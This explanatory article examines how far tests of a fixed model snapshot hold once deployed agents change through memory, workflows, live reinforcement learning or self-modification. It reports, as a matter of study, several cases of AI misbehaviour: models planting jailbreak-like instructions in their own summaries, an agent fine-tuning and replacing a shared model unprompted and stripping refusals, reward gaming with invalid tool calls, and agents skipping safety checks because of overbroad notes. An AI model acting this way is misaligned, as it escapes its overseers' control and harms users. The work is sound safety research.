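# Validating a model snapshot when deployed systems keep learning and acting

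## What does the three-part plan validate, and when?

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what the people who build and use them intend. In the standard methods, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. In July 2023 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published a plan for systems so capable that people can no longer judge their answers. The plan was to use other AI systems to help supervise training, to understand how that training carries over to tasks nobody supervised, and to validate the resulting model by checking it for bad behavior or bad internal mechanisms before relying on it.

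Validation of this kind examines a fixed copy of a model, but many AI systems now change after release. Some write notes and read them weeks later, some receive new weights, and some work for so long that their own actions change the situations they face. How much we can conclude about such a system from testing the fixed copy depends first on what validation was meant to establish under the plan, and when.

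### Weights, snapshots and the usual order of work

A language model is a program with a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces for a given input. Training sets these weights. It starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, followed by shorter rounds that teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. During deployment, the model does real work for users, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change its weights.

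A snapshot is a copy of the model with its weights fixed at the time of testing. Users interact with the deployed system, which consists of the model, its memory, tools and instructions, and the software around it.

Most developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate the frozen copy, and deploy it if the results are acceptable, often with a "system card" that reports the tests. In practice, evaluation starts before training has finished. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 records that evaluators tested several snapshots from different points in training, including versions without the safety training, as well as the final release candidate. The final candidate needs its own test because one snapshot's results may not hold for the next, even under the same product name. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalls in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that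 early snapshots of Claude Opus 4 showed record rates of deception, most of which the company reduced before release.

### The plan of July 2023

Leike wrote the plan at OpenAI with Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. Their announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), set the goal of building "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as human researchers. OpenAI would then use vast amounts of computing power to run this researcher, and so align far more capable systems step by step. It promised the effort a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline.

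The authors listed three tasks for aligning the first such researcher: develop a scalable training method, validate the resulting model, and stress test the whole pipeline. Because the training method has two distinct components and the stress test checks whether the other techniques catch what they should, the tasks regroup into three pillars.

| Task in the 2023 list | What it involves | Pillar |
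|---|---|---|
| Scalable training method | AI help in judging tasks that people find hard to judge | Scalable oversight |
| Scalable training method | Understanding and controlling how training carries over to unsupervised tasks | Generalization |
| Validation of the resulting model | Automated search for problematic behavior and problematic internals | Validation |
| Stress test of the pipeline | Deliberately training misaligned models to see whether the techniques detect them | Validation |

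Joe Carlsmith's essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* divides the problem similarly. It considers separately whether an AI behaves well on inputs where failure would be harmless, whether the evidence about that behavior can be trusted, and whether the good behavior generalizes to inputs where failure would be dangerous.

Scalable oversight means using AI help to judge work that people cannot reliably judge alone, so that training has a sound signal. Leike explained it using code review in Filan's podcast interview *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). People are bad at finding bugs, but if a second model writes a critique that points to a suspicious line, a person can check that line and give a better training signal. People with such an assistant can then supervise the training of a system for harder tasks, and that system can help them supervise still harder ones. The approach relies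 on evaluation being easier than generation. To measure whether it works, researchers can plant a subtle flaw in a good answer, show people one of the two versions at random, and count how often they find the flaw with and without help. Filan objected that a critic might learn to write critiques that merely sound right to people. Leike agreed that this was a danger and wanted to run the experiments partly to find out how large it was.

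Generalization is how behavior learned on supervised tasks carries over to tasks and situations that were outside the supervision. However good the oversight, people will look at only a fraction of what a system does. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, put the problem in a form that researchers could study with existing models. They trained a small model on half of a dataset, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

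PGR = (larger model trained on the small model's labels − small model) ÷ (larger model trained on true labels − small model)

Each term in the PGR formula is an accuracy. A PGR of 0 means that the larger model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means that the teacher's errors did not reduce the larger model's accuracy. Ordinary training gave an average of around 0.2 on language tasks. Adding a loss term that favored the larger model's own confident answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, gave around 0.8. When the researchers wrote the teacher's answer into every question, which made it trivial to copy, PGR fell to 0.002 with ordinary training and about 0.05 with the added term. Good generalization in one set-up is therefore weak evidence of good generalization in another.

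### What validation was meant to establish

Training by these methods could still produce either a system that tries to do the research well and reports honestly, or one that behaves the same way under supervision while pursuing some other end, such as copying its own weights outside the company's control. Leike told Filan that telling these two apart was an important part of his team's job, and that it would take methods that developers do not use in training. A model rewarded in training for passing a test may have learned only to pass it, so a test kept out of training gives what Leike called an "independent signal".

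On this account, whether a technique counts as validation depends on how developers use it. Leike suggested training one model with scalable oversight and checking it with generalization methods, then doing the reverse with another model. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network, could be used to check both.

In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike described automated auditing, a form of validation that searches for bad behavior, as the best current measure. One model tries to draw out misconduct by putting the target model in a scenario, such as one where it faces shutdown unless it harms people. A separate model judges the transcript. Leike also called the method "very imperfect".

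The stress tests measure how good such checks are. Researchers train a model to deceive for a harmless aim, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase, and see whether the checks detect it. The experiment was meant to show how much help a model needs before it can lie consistently enough to pass, and Leike did not plan to repair these models.

Leike had a release decision in mind. He worried less about an obviously misaligned model, which he expected no one would deploy, than about a capable model that is probably fine but still worries a few experts, while each week of delay costs the company a lot of money. He saw better measurement as the way out of that situation.

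*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* restates the plan as a sequence. Developers obtain a model capable of automating alignment research, align it, validate "the resulting model", and then have it research how to align much stronger systems. They therefore validate a model, and do so after training it but before handing over the research. If the research yields a successor, developers would presumably repeat the cycle and validate the new model.

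A check at that point suited the kind of system the planners had in mind. Leike expected the automated researcher to handle small, self-contained tasks, each a few thousand tokens (word fragments) long, which a general recipe would combine. It would not need long-run goals. Burns and colleagues likewise assumed that pretrained models would be highly intelligent without being highly agentic. Their list of assumptions, which they called non-exhaustive, does not mention a model that changes after validation. An agent that works for months and learns as it goes fits these expectations less well than a chatbot does.

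OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, after both leaders had left, and folded its work into other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). The division of labor and the goal of an automated researcher both continued after the team was gone.

Part of that goal is already in operation. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the weak-to-strong problem with two small open models and reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for two human researchers. Their best method brought no significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on its production model Claude Sonnet 4. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's current chief scientist, calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment and doubts that a satisfactory theory of it will come soon, at least without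 help from more powerful AI. He therefore considers the ability to test alignment techniques empirically arguably more important than the techniques themselves.

### The condition that makes a test informative

Testing a system before deployment is informative if the same system is then used in situations like those tested. Suppose testers draw 1,000 tasks at random from the stream that users will later send, and the model fails on none of them. They can then be about 95% confident that its failure rate in use is below 0.3%. That bound no longer applies if the system changes after the test or if users' tasks come from a different source.

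In the favorable case, which machine learning researchers call IID ("independent and identically distributed"), the unchecked tasks come from the same distribution as the checked ones. Leike told Filan that he had at first wanted to avoid relying on generalization beyond this case, because neural networks generalize less well there and researchers understand the process poorly. Filan recalled an earlier blog post in which Leike proposed to keep training to stay in the IID case. The work on generalization began in the hope of saying something dependable about cases that are not IID.

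In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that this might fail. It argues in the main text that existing methods will break down because people cannot reliably supervise systems much smarter than they are. Footnote B adds that other assumptions could also break down. Its two examples are "favorable generalization properties during deployment" and models' inability to detect and undermine supervision during training. The footnote does not elaborate, and none of the three tasks specifically addresses change after deployment. OpenAI did expect the list to grow, writing that "we'll likely add entirely new research areas".

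Progress on weak-to-strong generalization does not settle the matter in the footnote. In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, an essay on how that research fits into the wider plan, Leike called generalization from training to deployment "quite different", although similar techniques might apply to it. A high PGR shows that a model has learned well from a weak teacher, but it doesn't directly measure how the model will behave in deployment.

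Even a model with unchanged weights may meet situations that differ from its tests in ways that matter. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, though the company had so far found only modest effects on behavior. A model with that ability could in principle behave differently outside tests, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal the difference.

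### A notation for systems that change

Most safety research evaluates what Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call a "static snapshot". Their own subject is agents that modify themselves, and for these they use a compact notation. The deployed system at step *i* is

θᵢ = (Mᵢ, memᵢ, Tᵢ, Wᵢ)

where M is the model with its weights, mem its memory, T the tools it can call, and W the workflow, which here includes the instructions and software that organize its work. At each step the system carries out a task. The trajectory τᵢ is the sequence of situations it met and actions it took, and rᵢ is the feedback, which may come from the environment or from the system's own assessment. An update rule *f* then produces the next version:

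θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Validation before release examines θ₀, and often only M₀. If the system is frozen, *f* changes nothing, and users at step 500 use the same θ₀ that the testers did. If an agent only keeps notes, mem changes from its tested state but M does not. If the agent also trains on its own experience, M changes too. Designers typically choose *f* to improve task performance, so safety stays constant only if something else maintains it.

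θ does not include the agent's surroundings. Even if the agent's four components never change, its own actions can lead it into situations unlike any in the test.

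## What can change in a deployed system after it has been tested?

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, separates the decisions that Shao and colleagues combine in their update rule *f*. After a task, some mechanism proposes candidate changes, such as a new memory entry or a new set of weights. A selection step picks one or none, and a final step commits, revises, ignores or quarantines the choice. In some products the agent does all of this itself, and in others an engineer approves every change.

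The table lists six channels through which a deployed system can change, starting with the shallowest.

| Channel | What changes | Who decides | Can people read it? | Can people reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer context within one task | The text the model works from | The user and the agent, through what they write and do | Yes | Yes, by starting a new session |
| Persistent memory | Notes that later sessions read | Usually the agent, sometimes the user | Yes, if the system stores text | Partly: deleting a note is easy, but tracing what the agent derived from it is hard |
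| New tools and workflows | Tools, saved procedures, instructions, surrounding code | The developer, the user or the agent | Mostly, with access to the files | Yes, if someone kept the earlier version |
| Replacement of the model | All the weights at once | The developer | No | Yes, while the old model remains available |
| Weight updates from live use | The weights, in many small steps | The developer, with users' reactions as data | No | Yes, by restoring an earlier version |
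| An agent retraining its own model | The weights | The agent, possibly without permission | No | Only if someone notices and kept the old weights |

Reversing a change in the system does not undo what the system did in the meantime, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

### Changes in text and software

A model's context is all the text it works from at a given moment, including its instructions, the conversation, the files it has opened and the results of its tool calls. When a long task fills the context, many agents write a summary of the work so far and continue from that instead of the original record. This step is called compaction.

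On September 16, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had written unauthorized instructions into these summaries during training (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves*). One training run, for an unreleased model in the Astra family, produced 27 summaries that resembled jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a model past its safety training. At least one of the unauthorized instructions changed later behavior. The cases come from training, so we can't use them to estimate how often released agents do the same.

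Persistent memory remains after a task ends. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can read standing notes from a file named CLAUDE.md, and several subagents working on parts of one task can share that file. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on agents that learn during deployment, describes this as an early example of shared memory.

Permission to store a note differs from permission to act on it, which Chen and colleagues call "activation authority". Suppose an assistant reads an email claiming that invoices from a certain supplier need no approval. A note recording that the email made this claim is harmless. If a later session retrieves the note and treats it as a rule, the assistant may pay an invoice that nobody approved, even though the note's wording has not changed. Deleting the note may not be enough, because the agent may already have copied its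 content into a summary, a saved procedure or another agent's notes. Chen and colleagues found little research on repairing these copies. They also cite evidence that experience from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe.

Both agents and developers can change a system's tools and workflows. An agent may save the steps of a successful task as a procedure to reuse, and a developer may add tools or rewrite the agent's instructions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) tracked developers' changes to five coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In all five, the text listing the agent's capabilities grew between the first and last versions examined, by up to 5,600 characters. Developers explained fewer than half of the changes to the instructions, mostly citing model behavior and rarely safety.

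The wording of an agent's instructions can change almost completely within months. In June 2025, 87% of the instruction segments in OpenCode, an open-source agent, matched Claude Code's. Between September and December that year, up to 90% matched Codex's. By August 2026, at least 95% of each agent's segments appeared in no other agent. A safety test of a model inside one of these products may therefore be weak evidence about the same model inside another product, or inside the same product a few months later.

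Some parts of a workflow exist only in code, such as the rules that decide which model handles a request or whether a safety check runs before or after an action. Changes to this code take effect whether or not the model follows its instructions, and someone who reads only the agent's prompts and notes will not see them.

### New weights from the developer

*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) reports that most language model providers give users new weights only in named releases every few months. The developer knows about each replacement in advance and can run a full set of tests first. However, the new model may inherit memories and saved procedures that its predecessor wrote, and the tests may miss a combination of model and inherited material that arises only in use.

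The three engineers work at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, and their own model changes much more often. The model, Cursor Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trains it on the record of accepted and rejected suggestions using reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely if they earned a high reward.

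Cursor wanted Tab to show fewer unwanted suggestions. One way to do this is to add a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a competing product, used a small statistical model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and held back any suggestion that scored below 15%. Such a filter leaves the main model unchanged, and engineers can inspect how each input affects the score. Cursor retrained Tab instead because it wanted a more general solution that drew on what Tab had already learned about code.

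In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion therefore increases the model's expected reward only if *p* is above 25%. The reward Cursor actually used also depends on the size of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

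This method needs data from the version being trained. Once an update changes the weights, records of the previous version's suggestions no longer give a correct estimate of how to improve the new one. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users to train the next. In 2025, rolling out a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. If requests arrive evenly through the day, about 25 to 33 million reach a version in that time.

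The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions stayed about the same (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from leaving out unwanted ones.

OpenAI's July 2023 plan placed validation between training and use, but for Tab, use is part of the training process. A test of every version has to fit into a cycle of about two hours, so longer tests can cover only some versions.

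Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that edits code and runs commands as an agent. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, they collect billions of tokens from the current version's work with users, convert users' responses into rewards and adjust all the model's weights. They test each new version for significant regressions before releasing it. In a comparison on live traffic, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

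Composer also learned two unwanted habits from the live reward. At first the engineers discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid tool call, so it learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail to avoid a negative reward. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The engineers caught this through monitoring and fixed both problems by changing how they computed the reward.

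Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and will object. That is plausible for failures that users notice, but their objections give less protection against changes that they like or never see.

SpaceX, a leading AI developer that makes the Grok models, has owned Cursor since August 14, 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Cursor has trained its Tab and Composer models on live use in cycles of a few hours, but it has not described doing this with Grok. Chen and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that fixed weights remain typical among deployed language models.

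### An agent that replaced its own model

People run the training at Cursor, but Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems* (September 2026) describes a coding agent that trained and replaced a model without being instructed to.

Irregular, an AI security company, built a system that used one model with openly available weights in two roles. One instance powered a coding agent. The other powered an application that the agent had to maintain. The application translated plain-language requests into commands in "kelp", a query language the researchers had invented. Both instances loaded their weights from the same checkpoint, or saved copy.

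The application initially scored 0% on a held-out set of kelp queries. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle those queries correctly. They did not mention training, weights or deployment, but the agent had access to the application's code, evaluation tools, training utilities, model weights and deployment path.

The coding agent identified the shared model as the source of the errors. Rather than change only the software around the model, it fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) and replaced the old version. The application then ran on the modified model, and so would every future instance of the coding agent.

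Irregular showed that a modification of this kind can remove a refusal the model learned earlier, and that the updated model could retain sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the original source. Both effects extended to every service and agent that used the shared model, including those unrelated to kelp.

The agents' choices depended strongly on their surroundings and their abilities:

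- Access to training tools and model weights made agents more likely to propose fine-tuning.
- A clear way to fix the problem in the application made them less likely to propose it.
- Capable models proposed fine-tuning even when nothing in the task or the code suggested it.
- Agents were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it.

The researchers had supplied everything the agent needed, and fine-tuning is a sensible way to teach a model an unfamiliar language, so the experiment can't establish how common such replacements are in real companies. It does show how an ordinary request can lead to one. Training and deployment may each be legitimate engineering steps even when nobody has authorized the lasting change they produce together. Irregular recommends that organizations control both whether an agent may modify the model and how they evaluate and approve the result.

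*Weight Coding* (2026) describes an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 that edits the weights of a recommender system in commercial use, while engineers still decide which candidates go to a live test and which of those to ship. The agent measures the effects of its edits on one day's data, remeasures large effects on other days, and discards edits whose effect changes sign. It evaluated more than 2,000 configurations.

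A model can also edit its own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes experiments in which a language model did so, including tests on a damaged copy of itself. A safeguard that monitors only training jobs would miss a direct edit.

### Bounded, legible and private changes

Two changes to the same part of a system, whether its weights or its memory, can carry very different risks. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares such changes using three distinctions, each of which is a matter of degree.

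An update process is unbounded if it can move the system arbitrarily far from the snapshot that developers tested. Developers then don't know how far the test results still apply. Text notes added on top of fixed weights are easier to keep within bounds, because developers can delete the notes to restore the tested model. Composer's engineers test each version for regressions, but in their account they don't describe a limit on how far the model may move from the first version over many updates.

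An update is legible if people or monitoring models can read it. When an agent keeps text notes, a filter can examine what the agent retained, which is more useful than knowing only what it was shown. Weight changes are mostly opaque, although interpretability methods may recover some of their content. Memory can also be opaque if the system stores internal activations (the numbers a network computes while it runs) instead of words. Even when notes are legible, someone has to read them, and an agent that works for months may write a great many.

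The last distinction is whether a change affects one instance or many. If an agent writes a mistaken conclusion in its own notes, only that agent's work suffers, but the same mistake in shared memory or weights can affect all instances at once. Irregular's agent changed a shared model, so the lost refusal was a problem beyond the application the agent had set out to repair.

The worst combination is an unbounded, opaque update shared by many instances. Developers could not read what had changed or remove it while keeping the rest, and they might have no unaffected instance to compare with. However, learning stored as text is easier to spread. An agent whose learning is all in text files can copy them far more easily than it could copy weights out of a company's servers, so any undesirable goals recorded in the files could spread to new agents.

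*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers it somewhat unlikely that companies will release agents with unbounded and opaque updates to the general public. It expects them to keep such agents mostly internal and release tested snapshots fairly often. Competition could change this, for example if open-source developers release such agents and they prove much more capable. Composer already falls between these two cases. Its updates are opaque and reach the public within hours, but Cursor trains it centrally and tests each version before release.

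### Changes in the surroundings

Freezing the weights, memory, tools and workflow would stop any change to the system from lasting beyond a task, but the system could still meet conditions unlike those of its test. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper on deployed reinforcement learning, lists four sources of "non-stationarity", a change in the pattern of situations an agent meets.

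The paper represents the environment as a function *e* that takes the history *h* of all actions and observations so far, along with the agent's next action *a*, and gives a probability for each possible next observation. Every action makes the history longer, so a deployed agent can never return to exactly the situation it was in before, even though testers can restart a simulation as often as they like.

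The first source of change is the agent's own actions. A recommender that keeps suggesting one sort of content may change what its users like. Similarly, when the ride-hailing company Lyft matches a driver with a rider, the trip moves the driver to another part of the city and so changes which matches are possible next. This would happen even if the matching system's weights were fixed, but the system Lyft introduced in 2021 also learned from the results. Lyft ran extensive trials in live operation before using it worldwide.

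The environment also changes for reasons outside the agent's control. Demand varies with the season, hardware wears out, and markets shift. Goals change too, as when a company adopts a stricter rule on customer data. An agent that passed its test under the old rule may fail under the new one, even if its behavior and tasks have not changed.

The remaining source is novelty, meaning sequences of events that did not occur in training. Behdin and colleagues consider novelty unavoidable because the world is more complex than anything an agent can represent. The dangerous cases are rare, very damaging events that an agent may treat as impossible. In their comparison of case studies, novelty is the main difficulty for Cursor Tab, which constantly encounters unfamiliar code, while Lyft's is the effects of its system's own actions.

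These rankings are the authors' judgments, not measurements, and are used to argue that many deployed agents should never stop learning. Even readers who reject that argument can use the four sources for validation, because they call for different tests. Testers can collect new tasks each season or rerun old tasks when a rule changes. Situations that the agent will create are much harder to prepare for. If an agent will spend three months rewriting a company's software, the program it will edit in the third month does not exist at the time of the test.

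## Does an agent become less safe as its memory grows?

Every note an agent stores can change what it does next, even if its weights stay the same after testing. In most experiments so far, agents with memory behaved less safely than the same agents without it. There is less evidence that the risk keeps rising as memory grows, and how much it rises depends on how the memory works.

The obvious test is to let an agent work for a long time and count its violations as its memory grows. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Remembering More, Risking More*, using 1,867 emails from January 2000 to August 2001. The emails came from a mailbox at Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. One agent drafted replies with a memory of earlier emails, and another drafted them without one. A language model judged whether each reply was unsafe, for example because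 it leaked private information or made a promise the agent had no authority to make.

Both agents accumulated violations. As Enron approached collapse, more email arrived and the topics became more sensitive, so even an agent without memory had more chances to commit them. The agent with memory committed more violations, but the counts could not show whether its growing memory was making it less safe.

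### Fixed probes and frozen memories

Al-Tawaha and colleagues removed this confound by keeping the test the same and varying only the memory:

1. They reset the agent and replayed the first ℓ interactions of a stream, which left the agent with the memory it would have had at that point.
2. They made the memory read-only and gave the agent 40 fixed test inputs, called probes. The agent could not store anything about one probe that might affect the next.
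3. They ran each probe again with the same model and settings but no memory.
4. They counted a memory-induced violation only if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved.
5. They increased ℓ by 200 interactions and repeated the test with the same probes.

The result at each length is

q(ℓ) = probes with a memory-induced violation ÷ all probes

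Because the probes never change, a rise in q(ℓ) cannot come from harder inputs.

The researchers ran eight memory designs on Enron mail and on two artificial streams of about 4,000 messages each, one for a medical practice and one for a university registrar. On the artificial streams, the rate for a short-term memory that returned only the most recent items stayed roughly flat, often between 10% and 20%. The rate rose to about 30–50% for four designs that searched more widely through older material: a plain long-term store, Generative Agents, Self-Controlled Memory and MemTree. Rates on Enron were lower, at roughly 5–15%, but the trend and the order of the designs were similar.

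When an agent retrieves memories widely, a question about one person is more likely to bring up material about another. Summaries add another risk because they can merge facts that were safe when kept separate. In one case, a memory system processed two emails about severance pay, one giving £15,000 for employee A and the other £25,000 for employee B. It stored a range of £15,000–£25,000 for European staff. When employee C asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000.

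Shuffling the interactions did not remove the upward trend, so the amount of stored content seems to matter more than its order. MemTree was a partial exception, since its rate fell substantially when the researchers shuffled every interaction individually.

The researchers built the hard probe set from harmless inputs on which at least one memory design had failed in a pilot run, so these percentages do not measure how often deployed agents commit violations. A random sample of inputs showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

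The judge also inflated the rates. A human reviewer checked 855 pairs of replies, of which the judge-based procedure had labeled 161 as memory-induced violations, and confirmed 81 of those. In one false alarm, a student had asked about his own graduation status and the agent had answered from his record. The reviewer found no memory-induced violations that the procedure had missed, so the published rates are upper bounds.

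Such errors might create a trend, although Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that they cannot because they raise the whole curve equally. The judge can only mistake a student's own record for a leak if the memory already contains that record, which becomes more likely as the memory grows. The audit breaks down errors by dataset and type, but not by memory length.

The same researchers built a detector that examines the input and the retrieved material before the agent replies, so that an operator could remove a risky item. It caught 97.0% of labeled violations in the medical stream and 98.4% in the registrar's. Its F1 scores, which also account for false alarms, were 0.692 and 0.573. Given these catch rates and F1 scores, about 46% of its warnings in the medical stream and 60% in the registrar's were false alarms, even by the judge's generous labels.

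### The same test on agents that use tools

Another experiment did not use the judge. It tested agents on OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms where an agent works inside the user's computer and keeps its memory in plain text files. The researchers placed unique strings in the files that held credentials. If one of these strings later appeared in the agent's reply, in a file it wrote or in its log of tool calls, the agent had exposed a credential.

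Each of 20 probes involved a routine job, such as running a health-check script that the agent had written earlier. The agent's own note on how to do the job led to the exposure. The researchers kept this note the same and varied only the amount of harmless developer conversation stored around it, from zero to 20,000 tokens.

Violation rates rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent flagged the problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 reached 10% on OpenClaw (two of the 20 probes) and 30% on SecLaw (six of the 20).

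This is better evidence for a trend than the office experiments, because a string match leaves little room for error and the models were fairly recent. But the samples are small and the cause is unclear. The extra text may have drawn attention away from safety instructions, or it may have made credentials seem routine, since much of it was about configurations and services. Filling the memory with text on an unrelated subject would help distinguish the two explanations.

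### Useful lessons in the wrong place

An agent's memory can also weaken its refusals. Shao and colleagues tested this with a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent spent three rounds fixing real software bugs and drew strategies from its attempts. They then asked it for harmful code, with those strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent apparently neither refused nor produced working harmful code.

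Telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently brought refusals back up to 66.9% and reduced successful attacks to 13.1%. The agent's weights were the same in all of these tests. A developer who tested only the version without memory would have recorded an almost perfect refusal rate.

Shao and colleagues compared agents given distilled strategies with agents given no added text, which leaves open whether any long addition would have had the same effect. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*. They gave five small models "skills", which are reusable instructions for tasks such as uploading files or recovering from an error. None of the skills contained a harmful aim. Across three benchmarks, the skills raised both accuracy on harmless tasks and the rate of unsafe actions on harmful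 requests by 10.3 percentage points.

The average rate of unsafe actions rose from about 43% without skills to 53.4% with skills chosen to fit the request. It was 43.4% with randomly chosen skills and 39.1% with neutral text of the same length. The increase therefore came from relevant instructions, since extra text alone did not raise the rate. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a cellphone. When given general guidance on carrying out household tasks, it recognized the danger but still put the phone in and turned the microwave on.

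Zhang and colleagues also let the skills improve over 100 rounds, using feedback only from harmless tasks. On average, accuracy rose by another 9.6 points and unsafe actions rose by another 4.9 points. Every final set of skills produced more unsafe actions than the set it started from. Selecting for usefulness had also made the agents better at harmful tasks, because harmful and harmless tasks share many steps.

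Newer and larger models can make similar mistakes on harmless requests. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents carry out minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When an agent asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In a new session, the researchers gave it a serious task in which a quick check or a question to the user would have revealed a problem.

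Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases when they had no notes. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66–81% of cases and Opus 4.7 in 35–58%, depending on the type of task. In one case, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account. Notes from coding chores had about as much effect on everyday tasks as on coding tasks.

Liang and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Suppose that acting without asking is right only in context *c*₀, the original chore. A complete note and a shortened one would be

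*m*(full) = (act, *c*₀)

*m*(gist) = (act, any context)

If an agent follows the complete note exactly, it acts without asking only during that kind of chore. If it follows the shortened note, it acts without asking on every task, and its rate of harmful actions rises from zero to the share of tasks outside *c*₀. Here the agent makes the error when it writes the note, but an agent can also make it later by applying a complete note too broadly.

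A model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction. These ratings did not consistently predict how often the agents then acted unsafely. That weakens the case for keeping memory as readable text, because a reader who sees that a note is too broad may still be unable to tell how much harm it will do.

Agents given the raw transcript of the chore instead of a note acted more safely in many cases. On tasks with a single decision, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions 4 to 20 times as often with notes as with transcripts. When the agent had to apply a batch of reviewed decisions, one of which was harmful, transcripts led to about as much damage as notes. Zhang and colleagues also found more unsafe actions with distilled skills than with the records they came from. Shortening a record seems to remove some of the conditions that made an action safe, but an agent can also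 overgeneralize from a complete record.

### Copying what earned a reward

In other experiments, the memory also contained the result of each action, and agents learned to repeat whatever had scored well. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each consisted of a history of past actions with their feedback, followed by a new request. In a medical case, reassuring replies had scored well in the history, and the agent told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply.

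Researchers gave models histories designed to make a bad shortcut look successful. Leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, copied the shortcut against the interests of users or the business in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model did so. An instruction to use memories only for reference reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. The experiment measures how susceptible models are to such histories, but not how often the histories arise in ordinary work.

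A simulated customer service agent built up its own history over 100 rounds. Its safety on ten test requests was stable until round 60, when it suddenly collapsed. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had given a refund to a customer with an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. One agent and ten requests are too few to estimate how common such collapses are, but a monthly test could miss one.

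Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, make the stronger claim that experience can push an aligned agent past a tipping point, after which it abandons the behavior it learned in training. They used two training methods, DPO and GRPO, to train versions of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to use a coding tool for mathematics. Each agent then solved between zero and five easy problems that did not need the tool before it faced one of 157 hard problems. Its context contained a record of its earlier choices and rewards.

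| Measure on hard problems | Easy problems solved first | GPT-4.1-mini | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B with DPO | Qwen3-4B with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 0 | 58.6% | 45.2% | 59.2% | 57.3% |
| Tool use | 1 | 47.8% | 52.9% | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| Tool use | 2 | 45.2% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 32.5% |
| Tool use | 3 | 45.9% | 32.5% | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Tool use | 4 | 49.7% | 27.4% | 37.6% | 22.3% |
| Tool use | 5 | 47.1% | 24.8% | 28.7% | 17.2% |
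| Accuracy | 0 | 32.5% | 54.8% | 62.4% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy | 1 | 26.8% | 52.9% | 52.9% | 52.2% |
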